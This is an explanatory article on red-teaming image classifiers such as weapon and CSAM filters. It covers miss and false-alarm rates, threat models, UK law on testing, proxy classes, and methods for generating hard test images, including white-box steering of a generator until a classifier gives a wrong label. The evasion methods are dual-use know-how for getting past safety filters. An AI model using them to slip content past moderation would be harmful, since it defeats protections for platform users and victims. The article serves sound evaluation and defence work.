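# Red-team evaluation of image classifiers with generated test images, and reporting the results to non-specialists

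## What is a red-team evaluation of an image classifier?

An image classifier is a computer model that takes an image and returns a score for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "weapon" and "no weapon". Social networks use classifiers to find uploaded pictures that break their rules, hospitals use them to pick out suspicious scans, and makers of image generators use them to check pictures before customers see them. A red-team evaluation is a test that searches for images on which the classifier fails, within limits stated beforehand. The people who run the test, called the red team, then write up the results, often for readers who will never examine the model themselves, such as product managers or regulators.

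In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the term "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian troops and red ones for the enemy. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency used red teams to test its own classified computer systems, and AI developers later borrowed the practice from computer security. The paper's working definition of AI red-teaming is structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation.

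### From pixels to a decision

To a computer, a colour picture is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 numbers. The classifier puts these through a long series of multiplications and additions. During training, an algorithm adjusts the coefficients, called weights, over many labelled images until errors become rare. One common way to organise this arithmetic is the vision transformer. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), a Google paper on an image-moderation model, explains that a vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words.

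The classifier ends up with one raw number per label. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number, then divides each result by the total. Raw numbers of 2 for "weapon" and 0 for "no weapon" give 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), a "weapon" score of 0.88. This does not necessarily mean there is an 88% chance that the picture shows a weapon, because a classifier can give a wrong label a high score.

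The operator sets a threshold to decide whether a score such as 0.88 is high enough to flag an image. The system flags every image that scores above the threshold and lets the rest through. The miss rate is the share of images with the target (here, a weapon) that the system fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of images without the target that it flags.

This example uses twenty pictures with invented scores. Ten show a handgun and score 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.86, 0.83, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.41 and 0.22. The other ten are harmless and score 0.85, 0.62, 0.54, 0.37, 0.31, 0.24, 0.15, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.02.

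| Threshold | Handguns missed | Miss rate | Harmless pictures flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0 of 10 | 0% |

Every row uses the same model. No threshold eliminates both types of error, because one harmless picture (perhaps a toy pistol) scores higher than six of the ten handguns.

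Which row is best depends on the use. *A Tale of Two Errors*, an explainer on fingerprint and face recognition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that a false-alarm rate nobody minds on a single phone could cause many disruptions a day at an airport. The choice also depends on how rare the target images are, which is why Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* warns against using 0.5 as a default. If a site receives 10,000 pictures a day and 100 of them show handguns, the classifier above would catch 80 of those at a threshold of 0.5 but also flag 2,970 harmless pictures. Moderators would open about 37 harmless pictures for every handgun picture caught.

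Thresholds vary widely in practice. *SafeVision* (2025), which compares image-safety classifiers, ran a nudity detector at 0.5, another detector of sexual content at 0.8, and a weapon detector at 0.9. A red team's report of a miss is incomplete unless it states the threshold.

### Searching instead of sampling

Testers usually evaluate a classifier by measuring its average accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed collection of labelled images chosen to represent some range of pictures. The best known is ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 mostly everyday categories. Benchmarks make it easy to compare models, as long as the labels are right. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 ImageNet pictures and found that 38% showed things from more than one category and 4% showed nothing from any category. One model's measured accuracy rose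 by 10.8 percentage points on the corrected labels.

In a red-team evaluation of an image classifier, testers make images to check for a weakness they suspect. For example, a classifier may score 95% on a benchmark of 10,000 pictures that includes no handgun photographed from above in dim light. A red team that suspects trouble there makes fifty such pictures, finds that the classifier misses thirty, and then tries other angles and lighting. Microsoft's red team argues in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) that benchmarks measure harms somebody has already thought of, while red teaming takes far more human effort but can find kinds of harm that no dataset covers yet. They see the two as complementary, since what a red team finds can go into the next benchmark.

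The classifier missed the handgun in thirty of the fifty pictures, or 60%, but the team picked those pictures because it expected the classifier to fail on them. The classifier may miss only 2% of handguns overall, though a hurried reader will conclude that it misses 60%.

A study of the social network Bluesky shows how much the choice of test sample can affect the results. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,000 random posts by hand and judged 2.7% of them unsafe. They also labelled 1,000 posts that Bluesky had left unflagged but that closely resembled posts it had moderated, and judged 34.6% of those unsafe, nearly thirteen times the share. Miss rates also varied with the sample, and not always in the direction one would guess. Given the full written policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 missed 33% of the unsafe posts in the random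 sample, 13% in the look-alike sample and 3% among posts that Bluesky had already labelled. The 33% is rough because it rests on only about 27 unsafe posts, but a reader's idea of the model would still depend heavily on which of the three figures they saw.

Making more attempts also inflates the figure. Attackers and red teams rarely stop at one try, and many studies count a success if any try works. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on a language model that draws 392 responses to each prompt. If each response independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The same arithmetic applies to a search that tries 392 altered versions of each picture, if each version independently has a 1% chance of getting past the classifier. The red team could then truthfully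 report that 98% of pictures got past the classifier, even though only 1% of the altered versions did.

As Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a failure rate obtained this way depends on the model, the search procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling method. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. Estimating the failure rate in use requires test images that represent the images in use, and enough of them to keep the margin of error small. A successful search does show that a particular image gets past the classifier at a particular threshold, which is enough for many decisions.

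### The threat model and the tester's access

The assumed attacker affects the result, so the team has to write a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks, sorts attackers' goals into disrupting a system, forcing wrong predictions and extracting private information. For image classifiers, the usual concern is wrong predictions. The catalogue also lists what attackers may control, from the training data down to only the ability to submit an image and see the output.

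A threat model for the handgun filter might describe a marketplace seller who wants to keep a gun advert up. The seller knows that the site uses an automatic filter but not which one, and has no influence on how it was trained. The seller can crop, edit or retake the photographs, but gets only about twenty uploads before the site closes the account. Each of these details helps determine which tests are relevant. For example, a search that needs 10,000 uploads per picture may be good research, but it is little help in predicting whether this seller would succeed.

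Microsoft's red team plays ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, as well as attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harm that people meet by accident is probably worse than the same harm provoked on purpose. For a classifier, the ordinary user may be someone with a cheap camera and bad light. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise teams to start with the damage a failure could do and work backwards to how it could happen, so that they don't choose attacks to test just because they are popular.

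Testers may have black-box or white-box access to the model. With black-box access they see only its outputs, which may be full scores or just "accepted" or "rejected". With white-box access they also see its internal weights, and can calculate which small changes to the pixels would lower the "weapon" score fastest. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and call anything between that and black-box "gray-box". White-box tests probe the worst case, while black-box tests are closer to what most outsiders can do.

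More access to a classifier does not guarantee more useful findings. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple tricks often work as well as calculated ones, and sometimes better. They cite a study of 100 web pages that had apparently evaded a phishing detector. The people who made the pages had relied on cropping, masking and stretched logos.

### Three kinds of test image

Target images are real images of the thing the classifier has to recognise. For many subjects, they are illegal to hold, private, rare or already in the training data, so the red team makes substitutes.

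A **generated image** comes from a generative model, a renderer or a program rather than a camera. *ShieldGemma 2* includes a written request for a Pointillist painting of a man firing an AK-47 into a busy market in Marrakech. Google's pipeline built such requests from a topic, a place, a style and other attributes, and an image generator turned them into pictures.

A **partly photorealistic image** mixes photographic and artificial parts, or looks only roughly like a photograph. One example is a photograph of a kitchen table with a computer-rendered handgun pasted into it.

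A **noisy image** contains random or structured disturbance. Adding heavy grain to the kitchen table image, so that the gun's outline is barely visible, tests whether the classifier misses the gun. The extreme case is pure coloured static, which contains no object, so any "weapon" flag is a false alarm.

The kinds of test image overlap. For example, a team can generate an image of a gun, paste it into a photograph and add grain. For any test image, people have to agree on what it shows before the team can count the classifier's answer as wrong.

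### When the classifier is a vision-language model

Many operators now put a question to a vision-language model, a general model that accepts images and text and answers in words, instead of training a classifier for each task. Google's moderation model, for example, receives an image, a written policy and the question of whether the image violates that policy, and it has to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No". Leaving aside two tuning constants, software then computes a score by dividing the probability the model assigns to "Yes" by the sum of the probabilities for "Yes" and "No", so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 0.75. Operators can conveniently change the rule by rewriting a paragraph, but this makes the tester's work harder.

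When a vision-language model classifies images, the wording of the question is part of the classifier. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) gave seven models the same inputs with 15 wordings of the same task. The "unsafe" score for a single input had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across wordings, enough to move many images across a threshold. The models also made more errors on the inputs whose scores varied most. The researchers chose thresholds that kept false alarms at or below 5% on one dataset, but the same thresholds produced an average false-alarm rate above 5% on a second dataset.

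Average accuracy can hide the effects of rewording a question. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), rewording a question about breast density changed between 3% and 38% of the answers, depending on the model, yet no model's accuracy moved by more than 5.4 points. The amount of instruction also matters. In the Bluesky study, adding detailed enforcement rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged.

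A model can give different answers to the same question. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was given the same prompt again, its answers matched on only about 89 to 90% of the video clips. So a single miss or a single pass may be a fluke.

If a model answers in words, someone has to translate its answers into labels, and the method affects the measured accuracy. Kisel and colleagues gave one model, LLaVA-OneVision, the list of 1,000 ImageNet categories and measured 43% accuracy when they counted every answer outside the list as wrong. Matching those answers to the nearest category raised accuracy to 53%. On the same pictures, accuracy was 62% when they let the model answer freely, without the list, and matched its answers to categories afterwards.

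Moving the threshold has little effect on models that reason in writing before they answer. The written reasoning usually determines the answer before the model gives it, so the score lands close to 0 or 1. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes this effect at Meta, where it made scores a poor guide for separating good decisions from bad ones. The paper's remedy is to sample several chains of reasoning and average the results, which takes more computation per image.

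Testers of such a system therefore have to record the exact question, the model version and settings, the rule that turns answers into labels, and the number of repeats. If the operator later edits the question, the results will apply to a classifier that is no longer in use.

### From scope to report

The team first sets the scope, which specifies the classifier, its threshold, the question it is given, the attacker to defend against, and the images nobody may make. The team then makes a first batch of test images, asks people to confirm what each one shows, runs them through the classifier and records every output. It uses the failures to design the next batch. When time or money runs out, the team repeats each failure to see whether it recurs, and groups those that do into findings, each a distinct, reproducible failure. It then makes fresh images to measure how often each finding occurs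 and under what conditions, and writes the vulnerability report. The operator ranks the findings by risk and repairs what it can. The team then tests again because, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta stress, a repair can introduce new problems. For example, an operator who lowers the threshold to catch the missed handguns will also flag more toys.

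## Why test without real target images?

A red team that tests a handgun filter can photograph handguns, but other target images are illegal, private, rare or already in the training data. Generating substitutes avoids some of these problems but rarely the legal one, because a generated version of an illegal image is often illegal too.

### Illegal images

The clearest case is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Platforms find known pictures by matching. A program reduces each upload to a short code, called a perceptual hash, and compares it with the codes of known illegal pictures. The code barely changes when somebody resizes the picture. Matching cannot recognise new pictures, so platforms also need classifiers (Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut, 2024, *Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse materials (CSAM)*). *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new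 child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK regulator Ofcom will require large platforms to detect previously unseen CSAM in publicly shared content. The rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

Classifiers that detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM) have to be tested, but an ordinary red team would commit a crime by collecting or generating the test images. In the UK, creating, possessing or distributing CSAM is illegal even if AI made it, according to a government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The law also covers "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that in several jurisdictions, including the United States, even a failed attempt to generate CSAM is unlawful, whatever the purpose.

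The legal details differ between countries. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, note that laws around the world forbid photographic AI images that reproduce a real child's likeness, while the status of drawings and other fictional depictions varies. Gullon-Scott (2026) argues in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain* that US and British law diverge on AI-generated images. A team with staff or servers in both countries needs legal advice in each.

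The law also limits how a team may search for test images. Suriyakumar and colleagues chose not to tune the inputs they fed to image generators, partly because tuned inputs might lead a generator to produce illegal images and the tuning might count as intent. A red team should have the same worry about any program that alters a picture step by step to raise a classifier's score for an illegal class.

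### Private images

A classifier that looks for intimate pictures shared without consent is meant to find pictures of real victims, and testing it on those pictures would expose the victims again. A generated picture avoids this only if the adult in it is invented, and UK law has a separate offence of creating a "purported intimate image" of a real adult.

Consent can be a problem even with harmless photographs that are already public. To find out whether somebody could adapt an image generator to depict a particular child, Creţu and colleagues downloaded a few photographs of three child actors from the children's social media profiles. They took publication there as a sign of consent. They later wondered whether they should have bought posed stock photographs instead, and they write that ideally they would have asked the child and a parent. They published none of the images, kept the labelling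 within the team and promised to delete the adapted models.

### Rare images

Gutfeter and colleagues worked with NASK-Dyżurnet, a Polish public agency that receives reports of illegal content. Its dataset had 19,266 images, but one of the agency's categories had fewer than 50. If a classifier missed 5 of 50 such images, the measured miss rate would be 10%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 21%. Splitting the 50 by lighting or camera angle would leave too few images in each group for a useful estimate.

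Collecting more real target images takes a lot of labeling when they are rare. In the Bluesky study, 2.7% of posts were unsafe. At that rate, a team would have to label about 37,000 posts to find 1,000 unsafe ones. Generating test images helps most with this problem, provided that failures on generated images predict failures on real ones.

### Images the classifier has already seen

A classifier may do well on a public test image because it was trained on that image. Creţu and colleagues found such an overlap when they compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in pictures. One of the models, LLaVA-7B, had trained on 595,000 images from a public collection called CC3M, and 1,983 of those were also in the 10,000-image benchmark drawn from the same collection. When the researchers repeated the test without the shared images, detection rates stayed within 2 to 3 percentage points of the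 original results and the ranking of methods did not change.

The overlap did little harm in that case, perhaps because the earlier training had not involved detecting children. But the researchers could check this only because they knew which images the model had trained on. A team testing a commercial classifier usually has no such list, so it is safer using pictures made after the training data was collected. These pictures don't have to be generated. The three child actors, for instance, became famous only after the researchers' training datasets were compiled, and the researchers confirmed that their generators could not depict them by name.

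### What UK law allows testers to do

In November 2025 the UK government proposed a legal route for approved testers. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explained that the law either prevented companies from testing whether an AI model could produce CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or made such testing a significant legal risk. Developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed. In the House of Lords, the government promised "rigorous conditions" for anyone it authorised (*Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, Parallel Parliament, 2025).

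The proposal became section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which has been in force since 29 June 2026. The section lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, including possessing indecent photographs of children and sharing intimate images. The regulations may impose conditions and fees, and may make it an offence, punishable by a fine, for testers to break the conditions. A tester has no defence under the section until such regulations are in force and the Secretary of State has authorised that tester.

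The defence may not cover testing a classifier, even for an authorised tester. The Act defines technology testing as finding out whether a technology can create prohibited material or help to create it. An upload filter creates nothing, so testing one appears to fall outside the definition. The defence is more likely to cover testing a safety filter inside an image generator, because testing whether the generator can produce illegal images also tests whether the filter stops them.

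The same Act makes it an offence to make or adapt an image generator for creating CSAM (*Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72*, 2026), though this offence was not yet in force in July 2026. Once it is, a team that fine-tuned a generator to make illegal test images would risk prosecution for the generator as well as the images.

### Testing by a body that holds the images

If a public agency may lawfully hold target images, researchers can test a classifier there without seeing the images themselves. Gutfeter and colleagues ran their classifiers on an isolated server at NASK-Dyżurnet, where only the agency's staff could view the restricted images, and received only aggregate results. The best classifiers distinguished sexually explicit images from other images with about 90% accuracy.

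Having an agency test the classifier on real target images and report only totals gives the most direct evidence of how it handles them, but a red team needs to see the classifier's failures to design the next batch of tests. Totals can show that a tenth of the answers were wrong, but not why. Gutfeter and colleagues suspected that some of the labels were wrong but could not check. A partial remedy is to agree in advance on groups for which the agency will report separate totals, such as blurred and sharp pictures. The agency's staff can then confirm or reject a suspected weakness without showing anyone an image.

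False alarms are much easier to study because they happen on harmless pictures, which anyone may look at. When the Polish researchers ran an early version of their classifier on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, it wrongly flagged people eating and close-ups of hands. These false alarms disappeared after the researchers added everyday photographs to the training data. An outside red team can also use ordinary photographs to test for false alarms, and needs substitute images only to measure misses.

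### Harmless proxy classes

A proxy class is a lawful subject that stands in for the target. Creţu and colleagues used "child wearing glasses" to study whether removing pictures of children from an image generator's training data would stop it from producing CSAM. CSAM combines two concepts, a child and sexually explicit conduct, so the researchers needed a harmless combination that also included a child. They chose glasses because glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers see that person as a child.

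The filter was weak. Even after filtering, an attacker needed at most 12 prompts to have a high probability of getting an image of a child wearing glasses. The researchers acknowledge that the proxy has limits. All their test images show faces and clothed people, whereas real abuse images may not show a face. They also assume that a generator combines concepts the same way in both cases, which they cannot check without committing a crime.

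Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2022) used a different kind of proxy in *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*. They tested whether an attacker could doctor a database of illegal-image hashes so that phones would report photographs taken at a chosen place. In place of illegal images, they used some of ImageNet's "superclasses", broad groups of its categories. When doctored entries made up 5% of the database, the attack reached surveillance rates above 40%.

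This proxy is easier to defend than the glasses. Perceptual hashing compares visual patterns regardless of what a picture means, so there is little reason to expect the attack to depend on whether the pictures are legal. But a classifier is built to tell one kind of content from another, so replacing the content may change the result completely.

### When does a proxy result carry over?

Gutfeter and colleagues tested how well adult pornography works as a proxy for CSAM. A classifier trained only on adult pornography and everyday photographs was 70.99% accurate on the agency's images, compared with 89.57% for a classifier trained on the agency's own data. About 64% of the agency's test images were sexually explicit, so a program that always answered "explicit" would have scored about 64%. On a public test set of adult pornography, the classifier trained on the proxy scored 79.41% and the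 other scored 74.47%, so a team with only that test set would have picked the classifier that did worse on the agency's images.

The researchers suspect that the two collections define sexual content differently. The adult set also consists of video frames, some of which make sense only as part of a sequence. So a proxy can share the target's general subject but differ in how people define the category, how the pictures were taken and which harmless pictures are borderline. In the agency's test set, 1,206 of the 2,770 neutral images contained nudity or mild erotic content, which makes them much harder to classify than holiday photographs.

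A more basic difficulty for a red team is that a finished classifier is unlikely to have a label for the proxy, "child wearing glasses". If the team retrains the classifier to recognise the proxy, or rewords the question it asks a vision-language model, it is no longer testing the classifier in use.

A team can stay closer to the real system by testing its parts. The Polish design has one model that estimates age and another that looks for sexually explicit content, and it labels a picture as CSAM only if both models flag it. Suppose each model catches 90% of the target images. The whole system then catches 81% if their errors are independent, and between 80% and 90% depending on how the errors overlap. This calculation depends on the 90% rates holding for real target images. They may be too high if the team measured them on ordinary portraits and adult pornography.

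A proxy result is most likely to carry over when the proxy and the target share whatever causes the failure. If a filter shrinks every upload to 224 by 224 pixels, small details vanish from all pictures, lawful or not. But if the filter fails because it relies on faces, tests on a proxy set whose pictures all show faces will never reveal the problem. A team should therefore state the suspected cause and test it on several unrelated proxies. An authorised body can then do the final check. The team sends it a program that, for example, blurs pictures by a set amount, and the body runs the program on its own images and returns the miss rates with and without the blur.

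### Assessment without generating anything

Suriyakumar and colleagues screen LoRA files to determine whether someone has trained them to produce CSAM, without generating any images. LoRA files are small add-ons that specialise an image generator in a subject or style, and people share them on public websites.

An image generator of this type starts from random noise and removes it in steps, and then a last component turns the result into a visible picture. The researchers install the add-on, feed in many noise inputs and record the generator's internal values at each step, but never run the last component. They then average the recorded values over all inputs and steps. A simple classifier, trained on the averages from add-ons whose purpose is known, sorts new add-ons into ordinary, adult and CSAM.

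The method flagged every CSAM add-on for three generators and wrongly flagged at most about 4% of ordinary add-ons. Authorised bodies kept the CSAM add-ons throughout. The test included only 18, 34 and 74 of them for the three generators, and with no misses in 18, a true miss rate of up to about 15% is still plausible.

The researchers also tried to defeat their own method, using adult and ordinary add-ons. A rival method, which examined an add-on's weights directly, relied on adult add-ons tending to have larger weights. When the researchers rescaled all the weights to a common size, the chance that the rival method ranked a random adult add-on above a random ordinary one fell from 92% to 83%. The figure for their own method rose from 92% to 94%.

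All this concerns what a generator has learned to produce, but a red team wants to know what a classifier fails to recognise. With white-box access, the team could easily record a classifier's internal values. To interpret them, however, it would need one set of classifiers known to miss the target images and another known to catch them. Only an organisation that holds such images could determine which classifiers belong in each set.

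## How are the test images made?

Substitute test images range from near-photographs to a few coloured dots on a black canvas. The methods differ in how much the tester controls and in where the label comes from. Every method relies on real photographs at some stage, which is a problem when the team cannot lawfully hold real pictures of the target.

### Pictures from a written description

The most realistic generated images come from text-to-image generators, and most of the generators in the studies below are diffusion models. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, explain how such a model learns. A program adds random noise to a real photograph in small steps until only static is left, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise in these spoiled pictures. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure static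 and removes the estimated noise in many small steps. At each step the network also receives a written description, called a prompt, which steers the picture towards, say, a handgun on a kitchen table. The same prompt gives a different picture when the generator starts from different static.

Testers use the prompt both to control what the generator draws and to label the result. A person or an AI agent writes the prompt, or a template supplies it. If the prompt is for a handgun, the team labels the image "handgun". Prompts give testers only loose control over the image. "Dim light" doesn't specify how dim, a new prompt may change the gun along with the light, and sometimes the generator draws something that isn't a gun.

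Real data enters the test images through the generator, which learned what handguns look like from captioned photographs. Prompts can also come from real pictures. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), a vision-language model described real images, and generators made new images from the descriptions. A classifier could still tell the generated images from the real ones with very high confidence, but the error on generated images gave a rough indication of the error on real ones.

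Ordinary prompts tend to produce pictures that are easy to classify. *GenSyn10* (2026) is a set of 60,000 pictures from three generators, in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. The best classifier trained only on the real photographs labelled 96.86% of the generated pictures correctly.

A newer generator does not necessarily make harder pictures. For *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), researchers trained networks of the same type, each on pictures from a different generator. The network trained on Qwen pictures was right on 97.9% of fresh Qwen pictures but only 9.9% of real photographs. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much older generator, the figures were 79.6% and 45.5%. The researchers attribute this to classes being easier to tell apart in generated pictures than in real ones. A red team that enters the prompt "a handgun" five hundred times may therefore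 get five hundred easily recognized handguns and a misleadingly high score.

### Keeping only the hard pictures

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *ImageNet-D* by generating many pictures and discarding the easy ones. They started with 113 kinds of everyday object and 547 variations (468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials). Combining every object with every variation gives about 62,000 pairs, with prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field", "a knitted backpack" and "a backpack made of leather". A version of Stable Diffusion turned the prompts into pictures.

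Before filtering, CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by scoring how well it matches the text of each label, got 94% to 96% of the generated pictures right, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs. The researchers then ran four models (three versions of CLIP and a conventional classifier) on the generated pictures and kept those that all four got wrong. Other models tend to get these pictures wrong too. As the researchers increased the number of filtering models from one to eight, the accuracy of models not used for filtering kept falling, though more slowly after the fourth.

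People then checked the pictures, because a mistake by the generator would otherwise be counted as a mistake by the classifier. Graduate students checked them first, and paid online workers judged a sample. The workers said whether they could recognise the object and whether somebody could use it for its normal purpose, so a very odd chair still counted if a person could sit on it. The researchers threw out the answers of workers who failed on control pictures, such as a ladle presented as a chair. Agreement among the remaining workers was 91%.

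The finished set, ImageNet-D, has 4,835 images, 3,764 of which vary the background. One shows a bench in a swimming pool, which CLIP labelled "swimming trunks". ResNet-101, a conventional classifier, correctly identified 67.7% of ImageNet photographs and 12.6% of ImageNet-D images. These models are now outdated, but a comparison with filtered real photographs is still useful. The researchers applied the same kind of filter to ImageNet photographs and tested three models on those that remained.

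| Model | All ImageNet photographs | ImageNet photographs that passed the filter | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

All three models did worse on the hard photographs than on the hard generated pictures. Filtering can therefore produce drops of this size even without strange backgrounds or materials. Unlike the other models, the vision-language models LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 chose between the correct label and the wrong label that CLIP rated most plausible. LLaVA did no better on this task than the 50% expected from guessing.

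### Changing one thing by degrees

A prompt can ask for snow but cannot set the amount, and changing the prompt often rearranges the rest of the picture. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) controls the strength of a change with LoRA files, which are small add-ons that specialise a generator. It uses a separate add-on for each pairing of 100 ImageNet categories with 14 changes, such as heavy snow, fog, cartoon style and tattoo style. The add-on changes the generator's weights to θ + s·θ_LoRA, where θ is the original weights, θ_LoRA is the add-on's weights, and s is a strength that the tester chooses. For snow, s = 0 adds none, and larger values bury the object deeper in it. The add-on stays off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, when the layout forms, so the object keeps roughly its shape and position.

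By adjusting the strength of a change, a tester can look for the failure point, the lowest strength at which the classifier gets a picture wrong. Averages don't show this. In painting style, one vision transformer did better than the other models at low strength and worse at high strength. With snow, errors increased gradually, while in cartoon style many appeared at a strength of about 1.5. The researchers suggest that models may have switched to the label "comic book", which is an ImageNet category and a fairly reasonable answer.

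At high strength the add-on can erase the object, and the finished set of 192,168 pictures is too large to check by hand. The obvious automatic check is whether CLIP still matches the picture to its label. On pictures that people had labelled, this check caught 90% of those that had lost their object but also discarded 36% of the good ones. It discarded too many hard pictures, which made the classifier under test look more robust than it was. Dünkel and colleagues added a comparison between each picture and its unaltered version, which wrongly discarded only 12% of the good pictures while still catching 88% of the bad ones. A user study found that about 1% of the pictures in the final set did not show their category.

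To make the generated pictures resemble ImageNet, the researchers tuned the generator's internal "word" for each category on real ImageNet photographs. This raised a standard classifier's accuracy on unaltered generated pictures from 68% to 74%. A team without target images cannot tune the generator this way.

Dünkel and colleagues also compared their generated weather images with real photographs of bad weather from the OOD-CV dataset. A classifier stayed about 95% accurate on the generated images up to a strength of 1.5, then got worse from 2.0, especially in fog. It was even less accurate on the real photographs. The researchers attributed this to other differences in those photographs, such as image quality and size. Generated weather may also make images easier to classify than real weather does.

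### Steering the generator with the classifier

In the methods so far, the generator works without any information from the classifier while it makes a picture. Weissl and colleagues connect the two. Their method, HyNeA, requires white-box access and works on one picture at a time:

1. The generator makes a starting picture from static, for example of a pizza, and HyNeA takes some wrong label as its goal.
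2. HyNeA attaches a trainable copy of parts of the generator, called a hypernetwork. At first the copy has no effect.
3. The classifier's prediction goes into the hypernetwork, which nudges the generator while it makes the picture again.
4. A program computes a loss, a number that falls as the classifier's score for the wrong label rises and that grows as the picture drifts from the starting picture.
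5. Working backwards through the classifier and all the denoising steps, the program calculates how to adjust the hypernetwork's weights to reduce the loss.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the classifier gives a wrong answer or the budget runs out. For a classifier with many labels, the loss is the pixel-by-pixel distance between the two pictures minus the natural logarithm of the wrong label's score. The logarithm term adds 4.6 to the loss if that score is 0.01, but only 0.1 if it is 0.9.

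The researchers tested three ImageNet classifiers on ten categories, including pizza, stingray and teddy bear. The classifiers gave every HyNeA picture the intended wrong label. On average, HyNeA ran the classifier 17 to 25 times per picture and took 64 to 98 seconds. Mimicry, an older method that blends the internal codes of two generated pictures, ran the classifier about 2,500 times per picture and succeeded on 82% to 95% of pictures.

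The perfect score overstates the result, because altering a picture can also change its subject. In a survey with twenty valid responses, people judged that 79% of HyNeA's pictures still showed the original subject, compared with 29% of Mimicry's. So in perhaps a fifth of HyNeA's "failures", the classifier's change of answer may have been justified. This estimate is rough because the survey used only twenty HyNeA pictures.

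HyNeA also changed the classifier's answer on every generated face when the researchers targeted attributes such as "smiling" or "eyeglasses". This result is harder to interpret because the face generator takes no prompt, so the starting label comes from the classifier itself, and the survey did not cover faces. A changed answer can also be correct, for example if HyNeA removes a pair of glasses and the classifier stops detecting them.

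The ImageNet test has a related problem, because the researchers kept a starting picture only if the classifier under test recognised it. This is a convenient way to remove bad pictures, but it also removes good pictures that the classifier gets wrong without any steering, which a red team would want to keep.

Weissl and colleagues call the method "dataset-free" because it requires no collection of example failures. It does require a generator that can already produce images of the subject. In their work, the training images came from ImageNet, road scenes and photographs of faces.

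The search could take up to twenty minutes per picture when the adjustments to the hypernetwork were very small. Large adjustments made it quick but visibly damaged the picture.

### Rendered, pasted and edited pictures

Partly photorealistic images are less realistic but give the tester more control. In rendering, the tester places a three-dimensional computer model of an object in a virtual scene and sets the camera and lights with numerical values. The tester can turn a handgun by ten degrees and leave everything else unchanged. The label comes from the computer model, so it is correct unless something hides the gun or the gun is too small to make out. The images draw on real data because designers build the model from measurements and photographs.

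Rendering is hard to extend because, as Dünkel and colleagues point out, every category needs its own three-dimensional models, and some conditions, such as snow, are very hard to simulate. Rendering therefore suits a filter with one target better than a classifier with 1,000 labels. To test a handgun filter, for example, a team could buy or build twenty handgun models and then make as many pictures as it liked.

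A tester can make images with less work by cutting an object out of one picture and pasting it onto the background of another. The new picture keeps the object's label. ImageNet-9, a test set from 2020, uses this technique to check whether classifiers depend on backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues criticise its pictures because objects come out deformed or in the wrong place. ResNet-101 scored 81.9% on it, higher than on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but ImageNet-9 has only nine broad labels to choose from, so the higher score doesn't show that pasted pictures are easier.

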